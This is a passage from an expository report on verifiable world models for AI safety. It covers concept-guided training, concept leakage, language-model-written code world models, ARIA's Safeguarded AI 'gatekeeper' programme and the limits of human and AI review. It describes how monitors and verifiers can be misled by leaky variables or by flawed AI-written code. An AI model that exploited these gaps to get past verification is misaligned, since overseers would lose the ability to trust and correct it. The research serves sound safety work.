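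The developers supply the rules of the game in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a language for statements about sequences of states that come to an end. Its main operators are $\mathsf G$ ("at every step"), $\mathsf F$ ("at some step") and $\mathsf X$ ("at the next step"). The stricter workshop rule, that the arm must not move while a person is within reach, becomes

$$\mathsf G(\text{near} \to \text{still}).$$

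A recording breaks this rule if the arm moves in any frame while somebody is near. Rules that involve a delay need $\mathsf X$. For example, $\mathsf G(\text{stop} \to \mathsf{XXXX}\,\text{still})$ requires the arm to be stationary four steps after a stop command. Since $\mathsf X$ is false in the last frame, a stop command in the last four frames would break the delay rule whatever the arm did. A weaker "next", which counts as true when there is no next frame, avoids this problem.

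Training a neural network requires degrees of truth instead of just true and false. If "near" has degree $\alpha$ and "still" has degree $\beta$, the version of implication that worked best in training gives "near → still" the degree $1 - \alpha + \alpha\beta$, and $\mathsf G$ multiplies the degrees from all the frames. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, one frame has degree 0.28. Two such frames lower the degree for the whole recording to about 0.08, even if every other frame satisfies the rule completely.

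CGWM uses three kinds of formula. Constraints hold in every recording. The workshop rule could be one if an existing safety scanner had always stopped the arm in time. Transition rules, such as "the door stays closed until the agent stands on the button", determine the next state. Specification formulas hold in some recordings but not others, and they supply the only labels. Two Rooms has three labels per game: whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it ever stepped on lava and whether the door ever opened. In the workshop, the label for $\mathsf F\,\text{near}$ would record whether anybody ever came within reach, so 500 approaches would need 500 labels instead of 150,000 labels for single frames.

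Only the encoder learns. The predictor has no adjustable parameters and simply applies the transition rules to the current state and action. The training loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + L_{\text{rules}} + L_{\text{next}} + w\,L_{\text{early}}.$$

The first compares the specification formulas with the labels, the second penalises broken constraints, and the third compares each predicted state with the encoding of the next image. The last part keeps the degrees of truth from settling at 0 or 1 too early, and its weight $w$ falls to zero halfway through training.

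An encoder trained with constraints can satisfy "near → still" perfectly by setting "near" to 0 in every frame, which is the worst possible error for a safety rule. Andreoni and colleagues therefore stop the loss for such a rule from changing the "if" part. The encoder can then learn "still" from the rule, but it has to learn "near" from other formulas.

### What CGWM achieved

The researchers compared CGWM with two other models. LeWM, the JEPA from the rollout tests, learns its own dynamics, and they read its latent states with a linear probe trained on the true concepts. NeSy-MM received the same rules and labels as CGWM but learned from sampled states that were either true or false. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for the two concepts that change during a game of Two Rooms, the agent's position and the door. Each model trained on 3,200 games.

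| Model | Current image | 40 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM without the protection for the "if" part | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| CGWM without the early-settling term | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| LeWM with a linear probe | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| NeSy-MM | 0.51 | 0.42 |

With only 50 training games, CGWM still scored 0.98 after 40 steps, while LeWM fell to 0.57. When used for planning, CGWM reached the goal in 96.3 per cent of the hardest standard games and 88.4 per cent of games with three times as much lava. In another variant, the door opened and closed at every step. After the researchers replaced the transition rules without changing the encoder, CGWM solved 94.9 per cent of these games, compared with 7.2 per cent for LeWM.

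CGWM's accuracy after 40 steps follows largely from the design. CGWM was given the exact rules of a deterministic game, so once it had read the first image correctly, its predictions had to be right. LeWM had to learn those rules from data. Comparing CGWM with NeSy-MM is a better test of the training method, because NeSy-MM had the same rules and still failed to learn the concepts properly. The perception task was also easy, because CGWM's encoder computes each cell's concepts from that cell's own 8-by-8-pixel block.

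Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes complete rules, a deterministic environment and concepts visible in a single image. The workshop meets none of these conditions, since nobody can write a rule for where a person will walk next. With weaker rules, a model may learn a "reasoning shortcut", in which its concepts satisfy every formula and label but don't have their intended meanings. For example, if a lamp came on whenever somebody approached, the variable "near" could track the lamp and still fit all the training data.

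### Physically interpretable and verifiable world models

Two broader proposals aim at models of real environments. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, call a world model physically interpretable if some function $v$ turns its latent states into physical variables and

$$v(\text{dyn}(z)) = \text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z)).$$

This is dynamics equivariance again, but for physical variables instead of latent states. The paper recommends four design principles:

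1. Give separate parts of the latent state separate jobs, such as the robot's own motion, the motion of others and the remaining scenery.
2. Make latent variables change only when they should. Dimming the lights should not alter a position, and moving an object should alter it by the right amount.
3. Use every available kind of label, including exact values, ranges and physical knowledge, such as the fact that velocity is the change in position.
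4. Generate different parts of the image with separate small networks, which a verifier can analyse more easily than one large one.

The third principle matters because exact labels are scarce. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) assumes that nobody can measure the true physical state precisely, so it labels each training image with a distribution of possible states.

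Peper and colleagues tested their principles on two simulations, a pole balanced on a cart and a lunar lander. The first three reduced errors in predicting physical states, although the second made little difference for the cart. They applied the fourth by splitting the lander's image among three networks, which cut the number of parameters by 78 per cent but lowered a measure of similarity to the real image from 0.87 to 0.63.

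The other proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), is a research agenda without experiments. It describes agents that learn a world model while a verifier repeatedly checks it. In one example, a delivery robot discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the training data contained no forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the model's error in that area is unknown.

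| Part of the proposal | Demonstrated | Still a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Named physical variables (Peper and colleagues) | Better predictions in two simple simulations | Scenes with many moving people or vehicles |
| Separate image generators (Peper and colleagues) | Smaller networks, with worse images | A safety proof that uses them, and a bound on the gap between model and reality |
| Measured model error (Delgrange) | Earlier systems learned models with a measurable error | Keeping the measurement valid as the agent enters new areas |
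| Checks during learning (Delgrange) | Theorems guaranteeing that some updates do not make a neural controller worse | Practical methods that also use the world model to choose actions |

Delgrange also wants language models to write new world models as programs when the environment changes, but notes that inconsistent programs and slow verification could hinder this.

### When a variable carries more than its name

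The main way a named variable can mislead is concept leakage, where it also carries other information that the predictor uses. Suppose the workshop model needs to know whether a person is walking towards the arm, but developers gave it no variable for direction. It could hide the direction in the exact value of "near":

| Person | Walking towards the arm | Walking away |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 0.9 | 0.7 |
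| Out of reach | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, "near" is always correct, so a monitor would work. But if an engineer changed 0.1 to 0.9 to see what would happen if the person were closer, the edit would fail because the model would also turn the person around. A verifier that treated "near" as either true or false would also miss a distinction that affects the predictions.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with a concepts-task leakage score. For a true concept $c$, its predicted value $\hat c$ and a prediction target $y$, the score is

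$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In the example, let $y$ be the direction of walking, with all four cases equally common. Whether somebody is actually within reach is independent of direction, so $I(c;y) = 0$. The direction can be read exactly from the model's value, so the score is at its maximum of 1. A second score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about one another.

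Accuracy can hide even severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two classifiers on rendered 3D shapes, and both got every concept and every label right. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true values. One classifier still got every label right. The other, which had been trained with less emphasis on learning the concepts, dropped to about 33 per cent accuracy because it relied on information that the true values do not contain.

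Replacing predicted concepts with true ones is therefore a useful test, and a fall in accuracy reliably indicates leakage. Good results are weaker evidence that a model doesn't leak, since some leaky designs also do well on this test. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds the check of retraining the model with concept labels shuffled among the images. Any accuracy that depends on the image must then come from something other than the labelled concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes tests that measure how well a model does using only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task. In one of its examples, a model stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

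A model can get a low leakage score by ignoring its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it predicted the label directly from the image.

### Reducing leakage and what it costs

The surest remedy for leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and train the predictor separately on true concept values, so that it never learns to use hidden information. Giving concept errors more weight during joint training also helps, but in experiments by Parisini and colleagues leakage never fell to zero, and too much weight hurt task performance. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that training a variable to predict a concept does not stop it from encoding other things, and adds a penalty on the extra information. CGWM is less prone to leakage than most designs because its fixed rules cannot learn to decode hidden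 information.

Strict separation lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five data sets and trained predictors on the true values of the rest. Accuracy fell from about 100 per cent to between 66 and 84 per cent. When they instead trained the models on the concepts and the task together, missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

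*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. In one experiment on a bird data set with only 22 labelled concepts, a strict model named the species correctly 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled variables reached 73.3 per cent and recognised the concepts about equally well. During training, the second model also had to predict the species with the true concept values inserted, which taught it to use those values. On average, about 4.3 of its five most important variables for each species matched those of the strict model, compared with only two when that training step was omitted.

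This argument works well for classifiers that advise an expert. It is weaker for a safety proof, because the model could store a person's movements in the 500 unlabelled variables, where the rule about "near" would not cover them. But a model without unlabelled variables cannot predict a burn or a fall if nobody lists the temperature of a metal part or a puddle of oil as a concept. Keeping the unlabelled variables in a separate block is a reasonable compromise for the workshop, since an auditor can at least probe that block for information about people.

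Before choosing, developers can test whether their list is complete. They could train one predictor on the scanners' measurements of every listed concept and another on the camera images, then compare how well each forecasts people's positions a second later. If the images give clearly better forecasts, the list is missing something. Walking direction would be an obvious candidate, and if it were added as a named variable, training would no longer reward the model for encoding it in "near".

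### Why the labels still need testing

A training label shows what the developers wanted a variable to mean. Whether the variable has that meaning for a visitor in a fire-protection suit depends on how the encoder generalises, as it does for a probe. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work from 2021 that examined which parts of an image influence concept predictors and found that even accurate predictors may rely on features unrelated to the concept. CGWM's tests provide little evidence about this, because they changed the layout and rules of the game but not the appearance of the objects.

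A named variable should therefore pass the same tests as a probe. If the dynamics are learned, it should pass them on predicted states as well as encoded ones. The leakage tests should also use new recordings, because Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections to concepts much less effective when conditions change.

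## World models written as code by AI and checked by people

Concept leakage is easier to find in a program than in a neural world model, because the program's predictions can depend on a walking direction hidden in the decimals of "near" only if some line of code extracts it. Experts need a long time to write a detailed world model by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that large language models could do most of the writing. The model would be a probabilistic program with named variables, which people would audit. It would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 of the framework's scale, depending on the audit. One of the main difficulties would be making its predictions accurate enough.

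For the workshop, the core of such a model could be this short:

```python
def step(state, command, p):        # one step is 0.1 seconds
    speed = max(command, state.speed - 0.1 * p.braking)
    nearest = max(0, state.nearest - 0.1 * p.walking)
    return State(speed, nearest)

def rule_broken(state):
    return state.nearest <= 0.9 and state.speed > 0.25
```

Here `speed` is the speed of the arm's tip and `nearest` is the distance to the nearest person, measured as before. The model assumes the worst case, in which the nearest person always walks straight towards the arm. Suppose `braking` is 2.5 metres per second squared, `walking` is 2 metres a second, and the arm is moving at 1 metre a second. If the controller commands a stop when the person is 1.5 metres away, the arm has slowed to 0.25 metres a second by the time the person is 0.9 metres away. If it commands the stop at 1.2 metres,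 the arm is still moving at 0.5 metres a second when the person is 0.8 metres away.

A verifier could prove both results from these lines. A reader can also see what the lines leave out, such as the possibility that someone is already close to the arm when they step out from behind a cabinet.

### Proposing, testing and repairing the code

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an early version of the loop that most later systems use:

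1. An agent takes at least ten actions and records the state before and after each one, along with any reward.
2. A language model, GPT-4 in this case, sees a random sample of the records and writes Python functions that predict the next state and the reward.
3. Software runs the functions on every record.
4. If some predictions are wrong, the language model receives those cases and repairs the code.
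5. The agent plans with the program. A new observation that contradicts it triggers another round of repairs.

Each repair produces a new program, so the system must choose which program to repair next. It estimates each program's chance of a successful repair with a Beta distribution. If a program explains a fraction $h$ of the records, the distribution's starting parameters are $1 + 5h$ and $1 + 5(1-h)$. A program that explains 60 per cent of the records starts with an expected chance of 0.57, and one that explains 50 per cent starts with 0.50. After three failed repairs, the first program's expected chance falls to 0.40, and the system will usually choose the second instead.

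Tang and colleagues also require the program to make the goal reachable. Among programs that fit the data, the agent prefers one in which some sequence of actions earns a reward, and it explores by trying that sequence. This speeds up learning in a game, but for a safety proof, developers should instead prefer programs that fit the data and still allow an accident.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". Each small program $i$ gives a probability distribution $p_i$ over the next observation $o_{t+1}$, and the system multiplies them:

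$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}.$$

The system chooses the weights $\theta_i$ that make the recorded observations most probable, and deletes programs with very low weights. Suppose one workshop program, "people keep walking", gives a probability of 0.8 that somebody comes closer in the next step, and another, "people stop when the arm moves", gives 0.3. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the products are $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.3} = 0.44$ for coming closer and $0.2 \times \sqrt{0.7} = 0.17$ for not coming closer. Dividing the first product by the sum of both gives a combined probability of 0.72.

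Language models can often write the form of a law but are poor at guessing its constants. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) therefore uses a language model to propose six programs that differ in structure and an optimiser to fit each program's constants to recordings. The system then keeps the program with the lowest error over five predicted steps on other recordings.

### Results from board games to images

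Board games suit this approach because people have already written down the rules. In 2025 Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues had a language model turn written rules into a Python simulator that a search program could use to plan moves, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the experiment on simple games. In Connect Four, a generated program predicted every tested transition correctly, and search using that program beat the same language model choosing its own moves by 29 games to 1. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) also found that programs ran four to six orders of magnitude faster than a language model predicting each step, which matters when a verifier has to examine many possible futures.

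By 2026 such systems could also learn rules that nobody had given them. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games shown as 64-by-64 grids of coloured cells, with no explanation of the rules. The agent writes code to find the objects in a grid and model how they behave. After each revision, it can replay the whole history of play to check that the program still explains it. The system also compares every prediction with what happens next and abandons a plan at the first mismatch.

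The table compares four systems. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross platforms and avoid skulls to reach a key. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets.

| System | Input to the program | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder, by Tang and colleagues | Lists of objects on a grid | 50 actions | Solved basic Sokoban levels |
| PoE-World, by Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Object positions from a detector | Under 1,000 demonstration frames, then at most 3,000 steps | Reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge, which a standard learning method failed to do in 20 million steps |
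| Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | Coloured grids | 57 per cent as many actions as first-time human players | Scored 99.2 per cent for completing levels efficiently; the same language model with ordinary coding tools scored 58.7 |
| VisualPatchWorld, by Bai and Xiong | Simulated camera images | About 50 recorded episodes per task | Succeeded in 87.6 per cent of attempts on four control tasks; the neural model LeWM succeeded in 85.8 |

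These programs need very little data, partly because the language models that write them already contain relevant knowledge from training. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of Sokoban. The comparison with LeWM shows only that code can perform about as well as a neural model on simple tasks, since the code's lead is small and LeWM used a different planner. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, VisualPatchWorld succeeded in 75.6 per cent of attempts and LeWM in 96 per cent.

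Like a neural world model, one written as code can be accurate enough for success at a task without being accurate enough for a proof. On randomly chosen frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31 per cent of the time.

Zeng and colleagues show why the checks matter. In one game, an agent without the replay tool revised its program to fit the current level, and the share of past observations that the program explained fell from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent. In another, an agent that did not check predictions during play assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. It took 42 more actions after the first mismatch and ran out of energy. Stopping at the first mismatch is enough in a game, but not in the workshop, where someone could already be injured by then.

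### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The best-known attempt to turn the proposal into working tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to its original thesis, published in early 2024 when Dalrymple was its director, the programme aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

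The programme has since moved away from that plan. In November 2025 it dropped a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the competition to its tools for writing and checking formal models. It later cancelled a planned call for projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity.

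Ammann adds in the current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million between them, that are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

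Cybersecurity is an easier place to start than a workshop, because much of what the model must describe is already code. "Robotics in human environments" appears only in the thesis's list of example applications. The project closest to an audited model of a human activity is about medicine supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

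### Bengio's distribution over readable theories

A single program can be wrong in a way that the data do not reveal. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI framework, proposes inferring a probability distribution over many theories $T$ from the data $D$:

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}.$$

For example, suppose one theory of the workshop is that people avoid the moving arm, so 95 per cent of those who approach step back in time. A second theory is that people pay less attention, so only 80 per cent do. Both theories start with a probability of 0.5. If all ten people in the recordings step back in time, the probability of the first theory rises to about 0.85 and that of the second falls to about 0.15.

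If the risk of an accident in a given period is one in a million under the first theory and one in 1,000 under the second, the average risk is about 0.00015, roughly 150 times the risk under the more probable theory alone. A system that kept only the best-fitting program would miss nearly all of this risk.

Nobody can list every theory, so exact calculation is usually impossible. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, developers could train a neural network to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability. With more training, the samples should come closer to the true distribution. Developers could also favour theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error, so that people can inspect them.

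This translation test shows that somebody can put a theory into words, but not that the theory uses "person" in the same sense as the specification. Having many theories gives reviewers more to audit, though they could start with whichever contributes most to the risk, which in the example is the less probable theory. The calculation also leaves out any danger that none of the sampled theories includes.

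### How much code people can check

The evidence does not show how many lines of an AI-written world model an expert can reliably check. The papers on these systems test programs by how well they predict and play, not by whether engineers can find their faults. Ammann's thesis sets goals for human review but reports no measurements of it.

The programs grow quickly as the environment becomes more complex. For Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder wrote under 100 lines, but its model wrongly allowed the player to fly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues needed more than 4,000 lines to represent platforms and ladders properly. Schema's program for MazeBench, a game world of 256 rooms, reached 2,012 lines after about 20,000 actions.

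Reading every line of a model once is not enough to be sure of finding every mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer can check 200 lines an hour. A 4,000-line model would take 20 hours, or half a working week, which is practical for a robot arm. But if the model contains 20 mistakes and the engineer has an independent 90 per cent chance of spotting each one, the chance of finding them all is only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent.

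Line counts also understate the work of reviewing programs that interact. In a weighted product of small programs, a reviewer can understand each one and still not know what they predict together, and 300 programs form 44,850 pairs. If the system keeps repairing its code, an approved version may be out of date by the next day, so a safety case would require freezing the program or reviewing every change.

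Human review can find errors that testing misses. Bai and Xiong obtained two programs that modelled a two-joint arm with the same law and almost identical constants, but only one limited how far the elbow could bend. The arm rarely reached that limit in the recordings, so the two programs had nearly the same error on new recordings. When the planner used the program without the limit, it sometimes commanded impossible angles, and success fell to 82.8 per cent. An engineer who knew the arm could notice the missing limit in the code, although missing lines are harder to spot than wrong ones.

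### When a variable's name is wrong

A variable's name has no effect on what the program computes, so it can mislead a reader. In one of the programs that Bai and Xiong print, a variable called `arm.x` holds the angle of a joint, though its name suggests a position. A careful reader would realise this because the program takes the variable's cosine a few lines later. The name came from a generic list of fields in the recorded data, not from the language model.

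Fitted constants can mislead in the same way. In one model of grasping, the recordings did not include how wide the gripper opened, so the data did not determine the grasp radius. The optimiser set it to 0.40 metres, and planning got worse even though the code had passed its tests.

Reading the code cannot reveal an error in how other software sets a variable. If a detector set the workshop's `nearest` to the distance from the arm's base to the centre of a person's body, every line of the program would look right, but someone whose centre was 1.2 metres away could still have a hand within the arm's reach. To find this error, an auditor has to compare the values of `nearest` with measurements, as with a probe.

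### Review with help from AI

AI could speed up review by looking for the cases that people should examine. Ammann wants tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and direct reviewers to the decisions they need to make. For the program above, such a tool could detect that the program has no variable for objects people carry, then generate a scene in which the arm hits a broom someone is carrying.

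Automatic tests already catch some mistakes. Bai and Xiong had a language model write code for how the block moves when pushed, and tested it on simple scenes. A version that passed the first seven tests led to success in only 53.1 per cent of attempts. This version rotated the block about the wrong point and ignored some pushes. The researchers added a test for each fault, and a version that passed all nine led to success in 83.1 per cent of attempts. Passing the original seven tests was therefore weak evidence that the code was right.

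AI reviewers may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. Bai and Xiong ran six earlier methods with three language models on the two-joint arm. Of the resulting programs, 17 loaded, and none of those calculated the fingertip's position from the joint angles. They moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, and a program with this error could still fit single steps well. *Mind-Studio* (2026) similarly criticizes many existing methods for reproducing transitions without capturing the mechanism behind them.

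Asking the language models for alternatives helped. One of the three found the correct law in every run when it had to propose six different laws. Another found it only after writing its own reference list of standard mechanisms. An auditor should therefore ask reviewing systems for rival models and look for situations where those models' predictions differ, instead of only asking whether the program looks correct.

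Proofs are easier to delegate to AI, because a small trusted program can check a proof however unreliable the AI that wrote it. No such program can check whether it is safe to assume that people move no faster than 2 metres a second. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand. She adds that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

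### Whether a rich environment fits into a program

Critics object that the real world is too complicated for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing chaotic dynamics as one reason. They also doubt that anyone could write an accurate and readable model of human behaviour, since such a model would amount to a generally intelligent AI.

The systems above support part of the objection. Piriyakulkij and colleagues consider it intractable to write one large program even for Atari games, let alone for the real world. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) found that a small, 7-billion-parameter language model failed once a program needed more than about eight interacting rules. Schema's 2,012-line program shows that stronger models can go much further. But MazeBench's designers gave it a finite set of rules, and nobody has written such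 a set for a workshop full of people.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so it does not have to be exact. Code offers several ways to do this. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) has a language model write code that marks every random event with a sampling command. *OPINE-World* (2026) combines a Python model with a separate record of probabilities. When nobody knows the probabilities, a program can allow a range of behaviour, as the workshop program does by assuming the worst case.

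Allowing a range of behaviour works well for the 0.4 seconds the arm takes to stop. But in five seconds a person moving at 2 metres a second can cover 10 metres, so in most workshops they could be anywhere. The model would still be correct, but the only provably safe plan would keep the arm slow. The range also covers only the kinds of event someone has written in, so a limit on walking speed does not account for a person who throws a spanner.

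Another reply is that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict their effects, so accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that such models can exist. The AI's own model could be a neural network that no one can read, and turning it into readable code might be as hard as the original problem.

This disagreement, like the one over access to latent variables, therefore depends on the rule. A cautious program can handle the workshop's speed limit, but none of these systems comes close to modelling everything that a rule against all harm would require.

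### Setting the variables from observations

A readable program still needs something to set its variables. The workshop program can calculate what follows when `nearest` is 1.5 metres, but it cannot work out that distance from a camera image. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by giving WorldCoder a list of objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used an object detector for Atari games and had to correct it by hand for each game. Schema's agent wrote its own code for finding objects, but the grids it worked with have exact colours and no shadows, glare or half-hidden people.

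Errors at this stage can make a good program fail. When Bai and Xiong read the images with simple colour rules, the software sometimes placed the robot's elbow on the wrong side, and success on the two-joint arm fell to 54.8 per cent. After they corrected how the software found the elbow, success rose to 100 per cent with the same program. For a task with a cube, they had to train a small neural network to estimate positions. The images were clean and simulated, and Bai and Xiong leave physical robots and cluttered scenes to future work.

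Some variables also require memory, such as the position of a colleague behind the cabinet. *PatchWorld* (2026) notes that WorldCoder and PoE-World mainly write rules for individual transitions and lack a persistent record of what the agent believes about things it cannot see.

Turning a program's state into images is a different task from working out the state from images. In *Code World Model* (2026), code tracks the state of a visual world, and a neural video model draws it. The code determines where every object is, so the system doesn't have to recognise anything. A robot starts with the image, so its designers need a detector, a probe or another sensor to supply values to the program. A proof about the program covers only those values.

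In the workshop, the depth scanners could set `nearest` directly. The speed rule might then need only the program, the scanners and the arm's brakes, without the video model's 512 latent variables. A rule about burns or falls would need more variables, and a neural network that sets them would have to pass the same tests as a probe.
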